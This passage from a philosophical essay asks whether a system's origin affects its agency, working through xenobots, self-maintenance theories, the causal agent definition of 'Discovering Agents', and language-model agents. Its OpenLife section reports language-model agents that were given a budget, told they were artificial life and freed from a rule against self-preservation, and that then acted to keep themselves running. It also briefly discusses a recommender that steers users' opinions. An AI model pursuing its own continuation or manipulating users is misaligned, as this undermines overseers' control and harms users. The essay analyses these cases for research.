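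The robot that changes sides is another example of this. It can betray its maker only by pursuing something its maker doesn't want, which it couldn't do if its goals were just its maker's goals. A defender of the argument can still say that the robot isn't really pursuing anything, but that claim needs a separate argument about how the robot works, because the fact that somebody designed it is no longer enough to establish it.

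### Hens, crawling robots and frog cells

The argument also assumes that we can separate things that evolved from things that someone designed, but domestic animals are hard to place. People have bred hens to lay far more eggs than their wild ancestors did and to have much less urge to sit on them. Sheepdog breeders kept a hunting animal's stalking and chasing but removed most of the killing. A collie that circles a flock is doing what people wanted collies to do, yet few people would say that only the breeders have the goal.

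Collie breeders merely adjusted goals that evolution had already supplied, and a defender might point this out in reply. But this reply makes ownership of a goal depend on how much the breeders changed it, and there is no obvious amount of breeding that would turn the dog's goal into the farmer's.

Some robots come from a process of selection but have no living ancestors. *Swarm Robotic Behaviors and Current Applications* describes how Lipson and Pollack evolved machines in simulation from bars, actuators and artificial neurons. They scored each machine by how far it could travel, then manufactured the best designs, which moved much as the simulated ones had. People chose the score, but the evolutionary process produced the bodies and the ways of moving, so it would be misleading to call these robots simply designed or simply evolved. They might not be agents on either description, since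 a machine can crawl a long way without detecting anything around it.

Xenobots are clusters of living cells from the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, which a team of computer scientists and biologists assembles into new shapes. In *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020) began with random simulated bodies made of passive and contracting blocks. An evolutionary algorithm scored each body by how far it moved in ten seconds and replaced the poor ones with altered copies of the better ones. The team ran this search 100 times, then discarded designs that stopped working when it added random noise to the simulation or that would be too hard to build.

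To build a design, the researchers took stem cells from early frog embryos, let them clump together, and carved the clump with tiny forceps and a hot wire. They added cells that grow into heart muscle, whose contractions pushed the body along, and suppressed the cilia, beating hairs that would otherwise have moved it. Six xenobots of one design travelled in the direction the simulation had predicted. When the team turned them upside down, they moved much less, as the simulation had also predicted, so their movement depended partly on their shape. The xenobots could also close up cuts, which nobody had selected them to do.

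*Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2021) describes simpler balls of about 3,000 skin cells that swam with their cilia. The team put twelve balls in a dish with some 60,000 loose stem cells. As the balls moved, they pushed loose cells into piles, and piles of at least 50 cells could grow over five days into new swimming balls. No new balls formed in dishes without parents. The process lasted one generation in four of the five trials and two in the fifth. An evolutionary search then found a C-shaped parent that gathered cells better, which raised the maximum to four generations. The offspring were still round, so they didn't inherit the new shape.

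It is hard to say whether a xenobot is designed or evolved. Its cells and their genes evolved, but an algorithm found its shape and a person carved it. Xenobots can build copies of themselves out of loose cells, an ability that natural selection never favoured in frog skin. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* cites this as a reason to ask what evolution "learned" in shaping the frog's genome, since the same genome can produce both a frog and a xenobot.

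A puzzling origin doesn't make something an agent. In *Biological Robots*, Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues (2023) give separate and partly conflicting views of the xenobots they made. Kriegman says no known mechanism links sensing to movement in the xenobot as a whole. A xenobot may seem to take an interest in an object and return to it, but a bundle of motors that sensed nothing would do the same when tipped into a new position. Blackiston, who built the xenobots, compares their muscles and cilia to wind-up toys and says the data don't support claims of cognition. By contrast, *Wetware network-based AI* credits xenobots with agency and goal-orientation.

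Kriegman's caution seems right for the xenobots of 2020 and 2021. Nothing they did shows that the body as a whole was trying to travel far or make copies. Travelling far was the researchers' goal, and if they had wanted the xenobots to stay put, the same movement would have been a failure. So a xenobot may have only a goal derived from its designers, even though it is made entirely of evolved cells, while a fully manufactured robot could have a goal of its own.

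### Levin's framework for evolved and engineered systems

Michael Levin, a biologist on the xenobot team, thinks cases like these call for a framework that covers cells, animals, robots and mixtures of them. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, he treats origin and composition as inessential features. They used to be good enough guides to what was an agent, because the familiar agents were all animals, but he expects them to fail as engineers build more unfamiliar things. He also thinks it is hopeless to look for a sharp line between true and "as if" cognition, since complex minds developed gradually from simpler systems.

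In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) define an agent as a system that can promote its goals. Robots, companies, viruses and thermostats all qualify, though to very different degrees. Following the psychologist William James, they define intelligence as the capacity to reach the same goal by different means. They compare agents by how far their goals extend in space and time. A bacterium might respond only to nearby sugar over the next few minutes, while a person can work for decades towards something on another continent.

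Levin and Resnik defend the framework on practical grounds. If a system has goals, an engineer can get it to do something complicated with a simple prompt, without controlling every step. They cite an experiment in which researchers applied a treatment for 24 hours and an animal's leg then regrew over a year and a half. They argue that thinking of cells as problem-solvers led to discoveries like this, which biologists had not predicted from molecular details but could explain with them afterwards.

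But a large result from a small prompt is weak evidence of a goal. Pressing one button starts a washing machine on a long, complicated programme that nobody has to control. James's definition suggests a better test, which is to block the usual route and see whether the system finds another. A washing machine with a blocked drain just stops. Levin and Resnik do recommend experiments that disturb a system in this way, and these experiments, more than the ratio of effort to results, could show that cells or machines have goals.

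Levin and Resnik also call the detection of agency observer-dependent and say that a goal exists whenever goal-based tools give good prediction and control. Dennett, by contrast, holds that how well goal-based descriptions predict is an objective fact about the system. Levin and Resnik's framework gives researchers good reason to test designed things instead of ruling them out because of their origin, but Soto and Sonnenschein could grant that goal-based tools work well on a robot and still deny that the robot has goals of its own.

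In his contribution to *Biological Robots*, Levin also warns that people have often mistreated humans and other animals because of differences that turned out to be irrelevant, and he expects origin and composition to prove irrelevant too. He may be right, but dropping origin as a test doesn't make the remaining tests easy for xenobots to pass. Levin says that researchers are still studying how much agency xenobots have, and Blackiston doesn't count them as organisms at all.

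## Self-maintenance as the mark of agency

A bacterium must take in food and repair its membrane to survive, so it seems to have its own standard of success, unlike an alarm clock, which succeeds or fails only by its owner's standard. Some philosophers and biologists think this difference separates agents from everything else. They define an agent as a system that maintains itself by regulating its interactions with its surroundings.

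### Kant on watches and organisms

The idea goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). Each part of a watch is there for the sake of the others, but no part makes the others. Desmond and Huneman, in *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, give the example of the minute hand, which comes from the watchmaker, not the rest of the watch. In an organism, the parts also produce and maintain one another. The gut supplies the heart with nutrients, for instance, and the heart supplies the gut with blood. Kant called such a thing an "organized and self-organizing being".

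Self-maintenance depends on how a thing's parts relate to one another. A watch whose wheels grew and repaired each other would have this property, whoever put in the first wheel. Kant thought that people could not make such a thing, but his claim concerns what people are able to make.

Kant was also cautious about whether organisms really have purposes. As Desmond and Huneman explain, he held only that we have to judge organisms in terms of purposes in order to study them, not that purposes are among the objective facts of nature. Someone who finds a regular hexagon in the sand will assume that somebody had a hexagon in mind, because the laws of nature make that shape no likelier than any other. In the same way, a bird's hollow bones and the placing of its wings and tail seem coincidental until we consider that they help it fly.

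Kant's modern followers usually drop this caution. According to *With Kant, Beyond Kant*, they cite Kant as a forerunner but base purposes on how organisms actually maintain themselves. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) do this for biological functions. On their account, a heart's function is to pump blood because pumping helps to maintain the body, which maintains the heart. Unlike a selected-effects function, which depends on what ancestral hearts did, this kind of function depends on the heart and body maintaining each other now.

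### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, turn the same idea into a definition of agency. They set three conditions, each necessary and all three together sufficient:

1. Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings.
2. Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its interaction with those surroundings.
3. Normativity: the interaction answers to norms that the system itself generates.

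A pen, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it convenient to group them. A gas in a container has an edge only because the container gives it one. A cell makes the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent's boundary can't depend on an observer, because the observer is also an agent and would need another observer, and so on without end. This shows that some agents must draw their own boundaries, but not that all must. If people draw their own, no further observer is needed, and the argument doesn't rule out people drawing a robot's boundary too.

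It is harder to say what makes a system the source of an interaction. It can't be supplying the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. It can't be having the most influence on what happens either, because a diver and someone who falls off the same cliff come down in almost the same way. The difference is that the diver brought the fall about. Barandiaran and colleagues express this with three equations:

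dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

Here S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations treat system and environment alike, since each changes in a way that depends on both. The third treats them differently, because in it the system's state changes some of the conditions, p, during some interval T. The diver's leg muscles, for example, replace standing on solid rock with falling freely. The environment can change such conditions by accident, but an agent does it systematically and repeatedly. The formula doesn't settle every case because, as its inventors admit, the modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as a variable.

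The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease show why a third condition is needed. The person is an individual and the source of the movements, but the tremors are not actions, because they are not subject to any norm of the person's. Conversely, when a mother warms her kitten, the warmth meets a norm that the kitten's body sets, but the mother is the source of it.

Barandiaran and colleagues derive such norms from the fact that living things are precarious. Unlike a planet, which can't fail to follow the laws of physics, a cell can fail to recover from a disturbance, and then it falls apart. There are therefore things it has to do to go on existing.

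A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism makes the molecules that carry out its chemical reactions and the membrane that holds them together. The metabolism's needs make sugar good for the bacterium and a chemical that damages the membrane bad for it, whatever an observer thinks. The bacterium acts on this difference by registering whether the sugar around it is getting more or less concentrated and changing how often its flagella, the filaments that propel it, switch their direction of rotation. On average this brings it to more sugar, which keeps the metabolism going. It doesn't need any notion of space to do this, since it registers only changes in concentration.

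Under the full definition, an agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and helps keep at least one other going, so any of them would run down in isolation. The network also needs certain conditions in its environment, and it adjusts its interaction with the environment in ways that help maintain some of its processes.

This definition rules out some systems that look self-sustaining. When the bottom of a layer of liquid is much hotter than the top, the liquid can form a regular pattern of currents, and the pattern can survive if someone moves the container's walls. But the pattern does nothing to regulate its supply of heat. The definition also rules out a tidying robot, because none of its parts keeps the others from wearing out.

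Moreno and Ruiz-Mirazo had already proposed a narrower account, on which the simplest agents are chemical systems. One of their examples is a cell that pumps ions across its membrane against the direction they would drift, keeping its internal concentrations within limits it can survive. Barandiaran and colleagues also allow other kinds of networks, such as habits that sustain one another. They say that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of their view makes metabolism a requirement. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, also notes that the three conditions do not mention being alive.

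### A protocell in a flask and a man in a swamp

None of the conditions concerns how a system began, either. Researchers have made protocells, very simple cell-like systems, in the laboratory. A protocell that produced its own membrane and regulated what passed through it would be an agent by this definition, even if chemists had planned every step. The same would be true of a honeybee that chemists built from scratch because they wanted nectar.

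Barandiaran and colleagues say that agents may depend heavily on other agents to develop and evolve. But they present this as a fact about how agency comes about, which makes it a causal claim rather than a constitutive one.

They don't discuss chance duplicates, but their definition implies that Swampman is an agent as soon as he exists. His lungs supply his heart with oxygen, his heart supplies his lungs with blood, and he will die if he stays underwater. When the thin root snaps in his hand, he has failed by a standard that his own body sets, which is the sort of standard that Millikan has to rule out.

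Self-maintenance takes time. Barandiaran and colleagues remark that a frozen snapshot of a system is only "a picture of a dead organization". Swampman has not maintained anything in his first instant, but nobody maintains anything in an instant. Because he is a copy of a living body in motion, the processes that were under way in Davidson are under way in him too.

*Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions* (2023) raises a more serious doubt, arguing that explaining functions by organisation still requires some history. If a heart's function is supposed to explain why the heart is there, pumping must already have helped to keep it there. *Functions, Organization and Etiology* answers a similar criticism from the philosophers Artiga and Martinez. It replies that the organisational theory is about how the parts of a system depend on one another, not about a lineage.

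Very little depends on who is right about this. Even on the more demanding reading, Swampman's heart soon gets its function, once it has pumped enough blood to keep its own muscle alive. He would have to wait longer on Butlin's and Millikan's accounts. The past that the demanding reading requires is what the system has done since it came into existence, not how it originated, so a cell from a flask and a cell from a pond could both have it.

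### Potter and Mitchell's case for history

Some writers who start from self-maintenance give the past a larger role. In *Naturalising Agent Causation*, Potter and Mitchell (2022) ask what must be true for a whole organism, rather than one of its parts or an event in its surroundings, to cause what it does. They propose eight criteria, most of which concern how the organism works now. For example, it must stay physically distinct from its surroundings, generate its own activity and work as an integrated whole. But one criterion is "historicity", which means that past interactions with the world have shaped the organism and given its internal states their meaning.

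Potter and Mitchell start from the fact that a group of neurons responds to certain patterns of activity and ignores others. They look for what Dretske called the structuring cause, the reason those neurons respond to that pattern. They answer that the pattern means something to the animal, and that it gained this meaning because responding to it helped the animal's ancestors, or the animal itself earlier in life. Unlike Dretske, they hold that natural selection, and not only learning, can establish such a response.

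Barandiaran and colleagues hold that sugar is good for the bacterium because its metabolism needs sugar now, whereas Potter and Mitchell hold that sugar means something good to the bacterium because swimming towards it helped earlier generations survive. Both explanations work for ordinary bacteria, but they differ over an imagined bacterium with a sensor that steers it towards sugar regardless of what its metabolism is doing. Potter and Mitchell can say that the sensor's signal means food because of how the sensor evolved. Barandiaran and colleagues have more trouble with this case, since the swimming in their own example depends on the metabolism, and they admit that they don't know what to say about reflexes that work independently of the rest of the organism.

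The accounts also disagree about Swampman. Potter and Mitchell treat each criterion as necessary but a matter of degree, so presumably he would fall short at first and meet the criteria more fully as he gained experience. Their argument shows that history explains why an organism's parts are arranged as they are, but not that the same arrangement would mean nothing if it had come about by chance.

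Even if historicity is necessary for agency, that requirement doesn't limit agency to things that evolved. Potter and Mitchell say that systems other than organisms might meet their criteria, and they count learning as a source of meaning. A network that engineers trained would at least have the right general kind of history.

### Language models and the three conditions

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions to large language models such as those behind ChatGPT. They grant that these models easily qualify as agents if agency means representing the world and drawing inferences. On their own account of agency, though, the models clearly fail two of the conditions and partly fail the third.

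Language models don't meet the individuality condition because people build them, run them and keep them going. It isn't even clear whether the individual would be the text the model is processing, the network that processes it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that the models don't meet the normativity condition because answering badly doesn't threaten their existence, whereas a bacterium dies if it keeps swimming the wrong way. They also point out that people chose the measure of error that training reduces, and that models tend not to identify their mistakes until someone asks.

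The best of these reasons is that the models have nothing at stake. The claim about mistakes is out of date, because developers now train models to check their work, and the models often correct themselves unprompted. The fact that the training measure comes from outside shouldn't count for much either. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that people get social norms from outside, and that these norms can become a person's own when the person adopts them and succeeds or fails by them. So an outside source can't be enough to disqualify a machine's norms.

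Of the three conditions, the models partly meet only interactional asymmetry. A model responds only when prompted, but each word it writes becomes part of its next input. Developers can extend this loop by adding memory, planning methods, self-evaluation, tools, and contact with other models. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that these additions make the system more of a source of its own activity. But the additions don't give it a boundary it maintains or anything to lose, so products sold as "agents" still fail the other two conditions. Barandiaran and Almendros prefer to call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks".

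In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that no algorithm will ever be an agent. Organisms manufacture themselves, and their first goal, which nobody gave them, is to keep doing so. In Jaeger's view, an algorithm always works on behalf of someone else, because people supply its instructions, objective and data. Jaeger adds that organisms, unlike computers, have no separation between software and hardware. Organisms also live in a world full of vague and ambiguous problems, while algorithms can deal only with well-defined ones.

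The last of these claims no longer holds up, since language models now routinely handle vague requests. The claim about working on someone else's behalf is a version of the argument from derived goals, and the robot that outlives its sleeper is as much a problem for Jaeger as for others who use that argument. The remaining claim, about self-manufacture, is serious, but it isn't about origin. Jaeger predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory. Such a system would have makers, and Jaeger evidently doesn't think that would disqualify it.

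### Goals that don't keep the agent going

All these writers face the question of why continued existence should be the only source of goals. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Barandiaran and colleagues quote, wrote that "to be" is the intrinsic goal of metabolism. But a thing can need something to keep existing without having the goal of getting it. A campfire, for example, goes out when the wood runs out, but nobody thinks it has failed to achieve a goal.

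A defender of the self-maintenance view can reply that a bacterium swims towards sugar, while a fire does nothing to get more wood. That difference is real, but it is a difference in regulation, and a system can regulate its behaviour towards results other than its own survival, as a robot does when it goes back for a sock it dropped. Self-maintenance does provide a standard of success that doesn't depend on an observer, which many accounts of agency lack, but it takes a further argument to show that it provides the only such standard.

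Agents that sacrifice themselves make the problem more pressing. A honeybee's fatal sting, for example, does nothing to maintain the bee. Barandiaran and colleagues define a system as an agent with respect to a particular kind of interaction, which must help maintain some of the processes that make up the system. Taken literally, this makes a bee an agent when it gathers nectar but not when it defends the hive.

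Jaeger treats such cases as exceptions, most of which inclusive fitness explains. Inclusive fitness includes the offspring of an organism's relatives as well as its own, so a bee can spread its genes by dying for its sisters. This explains well why bees sting, but it appeals to what stinging did for earlier bees, and the account was supposed to derive norms from how the bee works now. One could say instead that the hive is the system that maintains itself, but then the sting seems to be the hive's action and not the bee's.

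Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as a network of habits that sustains itself through the person's actions, so a goal can serve the person's identity without serving the body. Their example is their own effort to write the paper well, which matters to them because they think of themselves as philosophers.

This works for a pianist who practises late into the night, but less well for a smoker who is trying to quit. Smoking is a clear example of a self-sustaining habit, and the smoker's goal is to end it. A defender could say that the smoker is protecting another part of their identity, such as being a responsible parent. That may be true, but if a defender can always find some part of a person's identity for a goal to protect, the theory fits any goal and no longer explains where goals come from.

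### Machines with something to lose

If the trouble with machines is that nothing is at stake for them, an engineer could try to put something at stake. Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *OpenLife* with six language-model agents that had memories, tools and internet access. Each agent had a budget, every call to the underlying model cost money, and an agent that ran out counted as dead. The researchers assigned no tasks. They wanted to see whether the agents could earn enough to stay alive, and they reported on about twelve weeks of the experiment.

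The agents started with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to support itself before the money ran out. From 9 May the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June one agent, called sami, sold a collection of its essays to a stranger for $5, enough to run for eight hours at that rate.

The agents did other things that look more lifelike. After frequent overnight wake-ups had been using up most of sami's daily budget and the researchers had made them less frequent, sami rewrote the file that describes who it is and added a greeting to "the next self who wakes up". After some bad experiences with strangers online, the agents began to record how far they trusted each contact. They also started to do more unprompted, but this increase came after the researchers had removed a rule against pursuing self-preservation from their instructions and told them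 that they were artificial life. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the new instructions from anything that emerged by itself.

Failing to earn a living doesn't show that these systems are not agents. A starving fox is still an agent, and so is a kitten that lives entirely on what its mother provides. It also doesn't matter much that an OpenLife agent "dies" only because of a rule the researchers made. People can lose their homes because of rules other people made about rent, and that threat is real.

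A better objection is that almost nothing an OpenLife agent does produces or repairs what it runs on. A kitten uses milk to grow and repair its own body. When sami sold its book, the money could at most have paid for more use of a model that other people built and keep running. Masumori and colleagues don't claim that their system produces itself. They observe that a model that is good at solving problems people give it is much worse at finding and solving the problems it needs to solve to keep running.

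An agent that earned the money to keep itself running would be a harder case. Its writing would bring in money, the money would buy more calls to the model, and the calls would produce more writing. Each of these processes would depend on another and run down without it, which is close to what the 2009 definition requires, and the definition doesn't require the processes to be chemical. Defenders of the definition would have to accept such a system as a candidate for agency or explain why keeping its account funded doesn't count as self-maintenance.

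The agents' unprofitable projects raise a different difficulty. At a stranger's suggestion, sami built a small computer game, and another agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music. If goals come only from self-maintenance, and these projects did nothing to maintain the agents, then the agents had no goals in carrying them out. A critic who thinks that language models have no goals would accept that result. But the same reasoning implies that a person who composed music that nobody bought had no goal in composing it, unless composing helped to maintain that person in some other way.

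## A causal definition that counts the process of creation

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it found out that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a drainpipe is not an agent under this definition, because it wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider. The definition doesn't limit what goals can be about, unlike the self-maintenance view, which holds that a system has a goal only if pursuing it helps to keep the system going.

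Most of the team worked at the AI company DeepMind. They wanted a way to detect AI systems that pursue goals, because such systems can be dangerous in situations their designers didn't anticipate. They argue that the scoring method of Orseau and colleagues uses only what a system actually does, so it could count a lucky fit like the rock's as the pursuit of a goal. A single choice between two options also gives the method little evidence, because naming a goal takes no fewer words than naming the choice.

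### A mouse on ice

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second, even with all the other variables held fixed. In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of three squares and goes left or right. Its choice affects which square it reaches, and the square affects whether it gets cheese, so the arrows run from choice to position to cheese.

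The floor is icy. The mouse moves the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and the mouse has to choose before it knows which. It can succeed either by moving as intended to the side with the cheese or by slipping there:

Going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

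A mouse that wants cheese should therefore go right. But a clockwork mouse that always rolls right would do the same, so the choice alone doesn't show that the mouse wants anything.

Kenton and colleagues separate the two by giving each variable a mechanism variable, which sets the rule the variable follows. The mechanism for the mouse's position is how slippery the floor is. The mechanism for the cheese is how often it is on each side, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy.

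If an experimenter picks the mouse up once and puts it in the left square, this changes the mouse's position but none of the rules. Putting the cheese on the left with probability 0.9 in every round does change a rule, or mechanism, and a mouse that plays many rounds can learn of the change. Going left now succeeds with probability 0.70 and going right with probability 0.30. If the mouse switches to going left, the graph gets an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's policy, and the mouse passes the test. The clockwork mouse fails because it keeps rolling right.

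Changing the ice works too. Suppose the cheese is usually on the right again, but the mouse now slides the wrong way three times out of four. Its best choice is to go left in order to end up on the right. A smaller change, however, might not alter the best choice. If the cheese were on the right 60 per cent of the time, with the original ice, going right would still succeed with probability 0.55, so the mouse would have no reason to change direction. A failure to adapt therefore counts against agency only if the change altered the best choice and the mouse could discover the change.

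Kenton and colleagues also check what the mouse is adapting for. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse is, the mouse should stop responding to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. If its choice no longer affects where it ends up, it should stop responding to where the cheese usually is. This second check rules out things that change with their surroundings but not for the sake of any result. A riverbed, for example, changes shape when the river's flow changes, and would do so even if its shape had no effect on the water.

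Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies every decision and goal under five assumptions. One is that agents always choose the best available policy, which real mice don't do. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds the decisions but may also find some that aren't there. In the comments on a forum summary of the paper, also called *Discovering Agents* (zac_kenton, 2022), co-author Tom Everitt wrote that the work is valuable mainly because it clarifies concepts, and that practical algorithms are almost irrelevant.

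### The thermostat and its designers

Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt to the change in what its switching does, Kenton and colleagues conclude that it is not an agent by itself. However, if the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have built the thermostat to switch it on when the room was too hot. The thermostat together with its creation process does adapt, so this larger system is an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition.

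The definition applies to reinforcement learning in the same way. If the environment changes, a network that has been trained and then frozen will usually keep making the moves that used to work. But if engineers had trained it in a different environment, it would have learned different moves. So the training process passes the test, and the frozen policy generally fails it.

In the forum discussion, Everitt extends this to evolution. A spinal reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so he says it reflects a decision by evolution, much as the thermostat "inherits its agency from the humans that designed it". He gives the same answer about an ant that fights for its queen. He contrasts such cases with "proper agents", such as humans, who are agents in themselves because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

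Natural selection seems to pass the test. If thick fur stopped helping animals to survive, later generations would have thinner fur, and the change would happen because of fur's effect on survival. But if natural selection has no goals, as Dennett's critics argue, then adapting to consequences can't be enough to make something an agent. Defenders of the definition must either count natural selection as an agent or add a condition that excludes it.

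### Whether origin becomes part of agency

For the two tidying robots themselves, this definition is origin-neutral, even though one got its settings from practice and the other got the same settings by luck. Suppose someone rewires their grippers so that the command to close opens them. If neither robot could learn any more, both would keep dropping socks and fail. If both could still learn, both would pass. Swampman would also pass on his first morning, since he would take another route if he found that the bank gave way under him.

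The definition can also be applied to a larger system made up of each robot and the process that created it. If the practised robot's gripper had worked the other way from the start, months of practice would have produced different settings. The engineer who typed in the other robot's settings by coincidence would have typed the same ones either way. Only the first larger system meets the definition, but the two aren't duplicates, because only the first contains a learning process. The definition therefore assigns agency to the larger system instead of the robot, without making the robot's own agency depend on its past.

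Everitt goes further in saying that the thermostat "inherits" some agency from its designers. If it has this agency because they would have built it differently, then an identical thermostat that came together by chance lacks it, which makes the account historical. But this kind of agency is hard to tell apart from a derived goal. Saying that the thermostat has inherited agency adds little to saying that its designers were agents who built it for a purpose.

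Roman Leventov, in a forum critique of *Discovering Agents*, objects that most people think of agents as physical things and would find it strange to count a thing plus the process that made it as an agent. The objection is strongest when the process is over. A design team that broke up twenty years ago won't redesign its thermostat if the heater changes tomorrow. The objection is weaker for a company that retrains its model every week, because the company and the model both exist now and will adapt together.

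The creation process can also affect which goals a system has. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposed content recommender that would aim for the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions, rather than for real clicks, which it could increase by making users' opinions more extreme. In theory, this removes any incentive to change what people think. But if engineers fitted the model to past clicks, that data already reflects how people's opinions changed after earlier recommendations. Had people reacted differently, the predictions and therefore the recommendations would have been different. Kenton and colleagues say the recommender can then count as influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

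Suppose another company wrote a model by hand that happened to make the same predictions. Its recommender would show the same people the same articles, yet on this analysis it would not be trying to influence their opinions. The only reason for this difference is how the two companies made their models. Knowing how the models were made helps predict what each company's next version will do, but it is doubtful that it tells us what the two current recommenders are trying to do.

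### When the change happens

Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on which variables a modeller includes. Their example includes a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer itself, and whether its readings are correct. In a model with all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are its goal. If the modeller leaves out only the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out only the readings, the blueprint is the decision, but its goal is to produce that thermometer.

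In the version without the blueprint, the diagram leaves out the designer, but the thermometer still counts as adapting because the designer would have made a different thermometer for a different temperature scale. The experimenter can remove the designer's influence only by changing the scale after the thermometer exists, which tests just the finished system. A change made before anyone has fixed the policy also tests the process that created the system.

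Whether to include the creation process depends on what one wants to know. Kenton and colleagues say it should often be included when the purpose is to detect goal-directed behaviour. That makes sense for an engineer who wants to know what further training would encourage. For someone who owns a robot and wants to know whether it will cope with a new gripper, only changes from now on are relevant. Asking whether a particular thing is an agent now is closer to the owner's question. The thermostat's designers can explain why it works as it does, but they no longer adjust anything.

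Another problem is that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism, as MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. The same causal model of a mouse can be written with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them. Everitt answers in the forum discussion that repeated rounds naturally separate mechanisms from ordinary variables. In the mouse example, what happens in one round is an ordinary variable, and the rule that holds from round to round is a mechanism. This helps with games and experiments, but less with ordinary life, which rarely divides into rounds.

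### Two verdicts on a frozen system

Unlike Kenton and colleagues, Butlin holds that a reinforcement learner is still an agent after its learning stops. But both accounts rely on much the same fact, that DQN would not have learned to pick up the key if doing so had never led to points. Butlin takes this as a reason to call the trained network an agent, while Kenton and colleagues take it as a reason to call the training process one.

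A program that keeps learning which of several slot machines pays best is not an agent on Butlin's account, but Kenton and colleagues use such a program to illustrate their method. Its policy in the second round depends on which machine it tried in the first and what it won, so the program will switch machines if the payouts change. By their definition, it is a simple agent.

A person with severe amnesia who can still make tea also passes the causal test, so the case doesn't favor Butlin's view. If someone reversed the kettle's switch, the person would notice that the water was still cold and press the switch the other way. People can adapt by thinking about what is in front of them, even if they forget it an hour later. A frozen game-playing network usually can't do this. If someone swapped the buttons for left and right, it would keep walking into the pit. The causal test explains why the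 network's habit of jumping over pits no longer works, although Butlin's verdict explains why it acquired the habit.

### Models that read about the change

Kenton and colleagues wrote before language models were widely used as agents, and their remark that trained policies don't adapt applies better to a game-playing network than to a current language model. Suppose a model with fixed weights manages a company's files, and its instructions say that from today the "delete" command archives a file and the "archive" command deletes it. When an employee asks it to get rid of a draft for good, the model switches to "archive" because the commands have new effects.

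Whether the model has changed its policy depends on what counts as the policy. If the policy is the whole rule relating inputs to outputs, and the instructions are among the inputs, then it hasn't changed, because the model was always disposed to use "archive" after reading those instructions. It has changed if the policy is the rule the model follows under one set of instructions. In a comment under the forum summary of the paper, the researcher Ryan Carey questioned whether what counts as a policy has an objectively right answer.

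The broader reading excludes too much, because it would also disqualify the mouse. One could describe the mouse's brain as following a single fixed rule that maps everything the mouse has experienced to its next move. On that description, the mouse never changes its policy, however often the cheese moves. Kenton and colleagues avoid this result by letting earlier rounds determine the policy for the current round. The same approach should apply to a language model that reads about its earlier attempts or about a change in what its commands do. Leventov similarly notes that people can switch to a new policy after a single event.

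Later work mostly counts this kind of adaptation. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) builds on Kenton and colleagues' definition and requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. A thermostat meets only the first condition. Language models adapt through the text in their context, without any change to their internal settings, while a robotic gripper that learns from failed grasps does change its settings.

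Engineers now treat the two methods as alternatives. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares fourteen ways for a language-model agent to adapt while in use. Some show the model its earlier attempts with feedback, some train a small set of added weights on those attempts, and others do both. So a system can have fixed weights without being frozen in the sense that matters for the test.

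*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes carrying out a policy from generating one. A system that generates a policy works out a course of action from its goals, observations and tools, so the particular policy doesn't exist in advance. On this view, the file-managing model's fixed weights generate its policies. *MMLA* (2026) uses "policy" more narrowly and doesn't count changes to a prompt or a stored memory as changes to the policy. It does this so that researchers can test separately for changes in the policy and in everything around it, but it acknowledges that the line is partly a matter of convention.

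However, the model might be told falsely that the commands have changed, and it would then archive the draft it was supposed to delete. People make the same mistake when someone misleads them, so the case still shows that the model's choice depends on information about what its actions do. A harder test is to swap the commands without telling the model. If it checks the folder, finds the draft in the archive and tries the other command, it has discovered the change itself. Experimenters could also tell the model that neither command works any more. If it still preferred "archive", it would seem to be reacting to the wording rather than the likely result.

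A model passes such tests because of abilities it has now. Training gave it those abilities, but a network that had the same weights by chance would pass too.

### Degrees of adaptation

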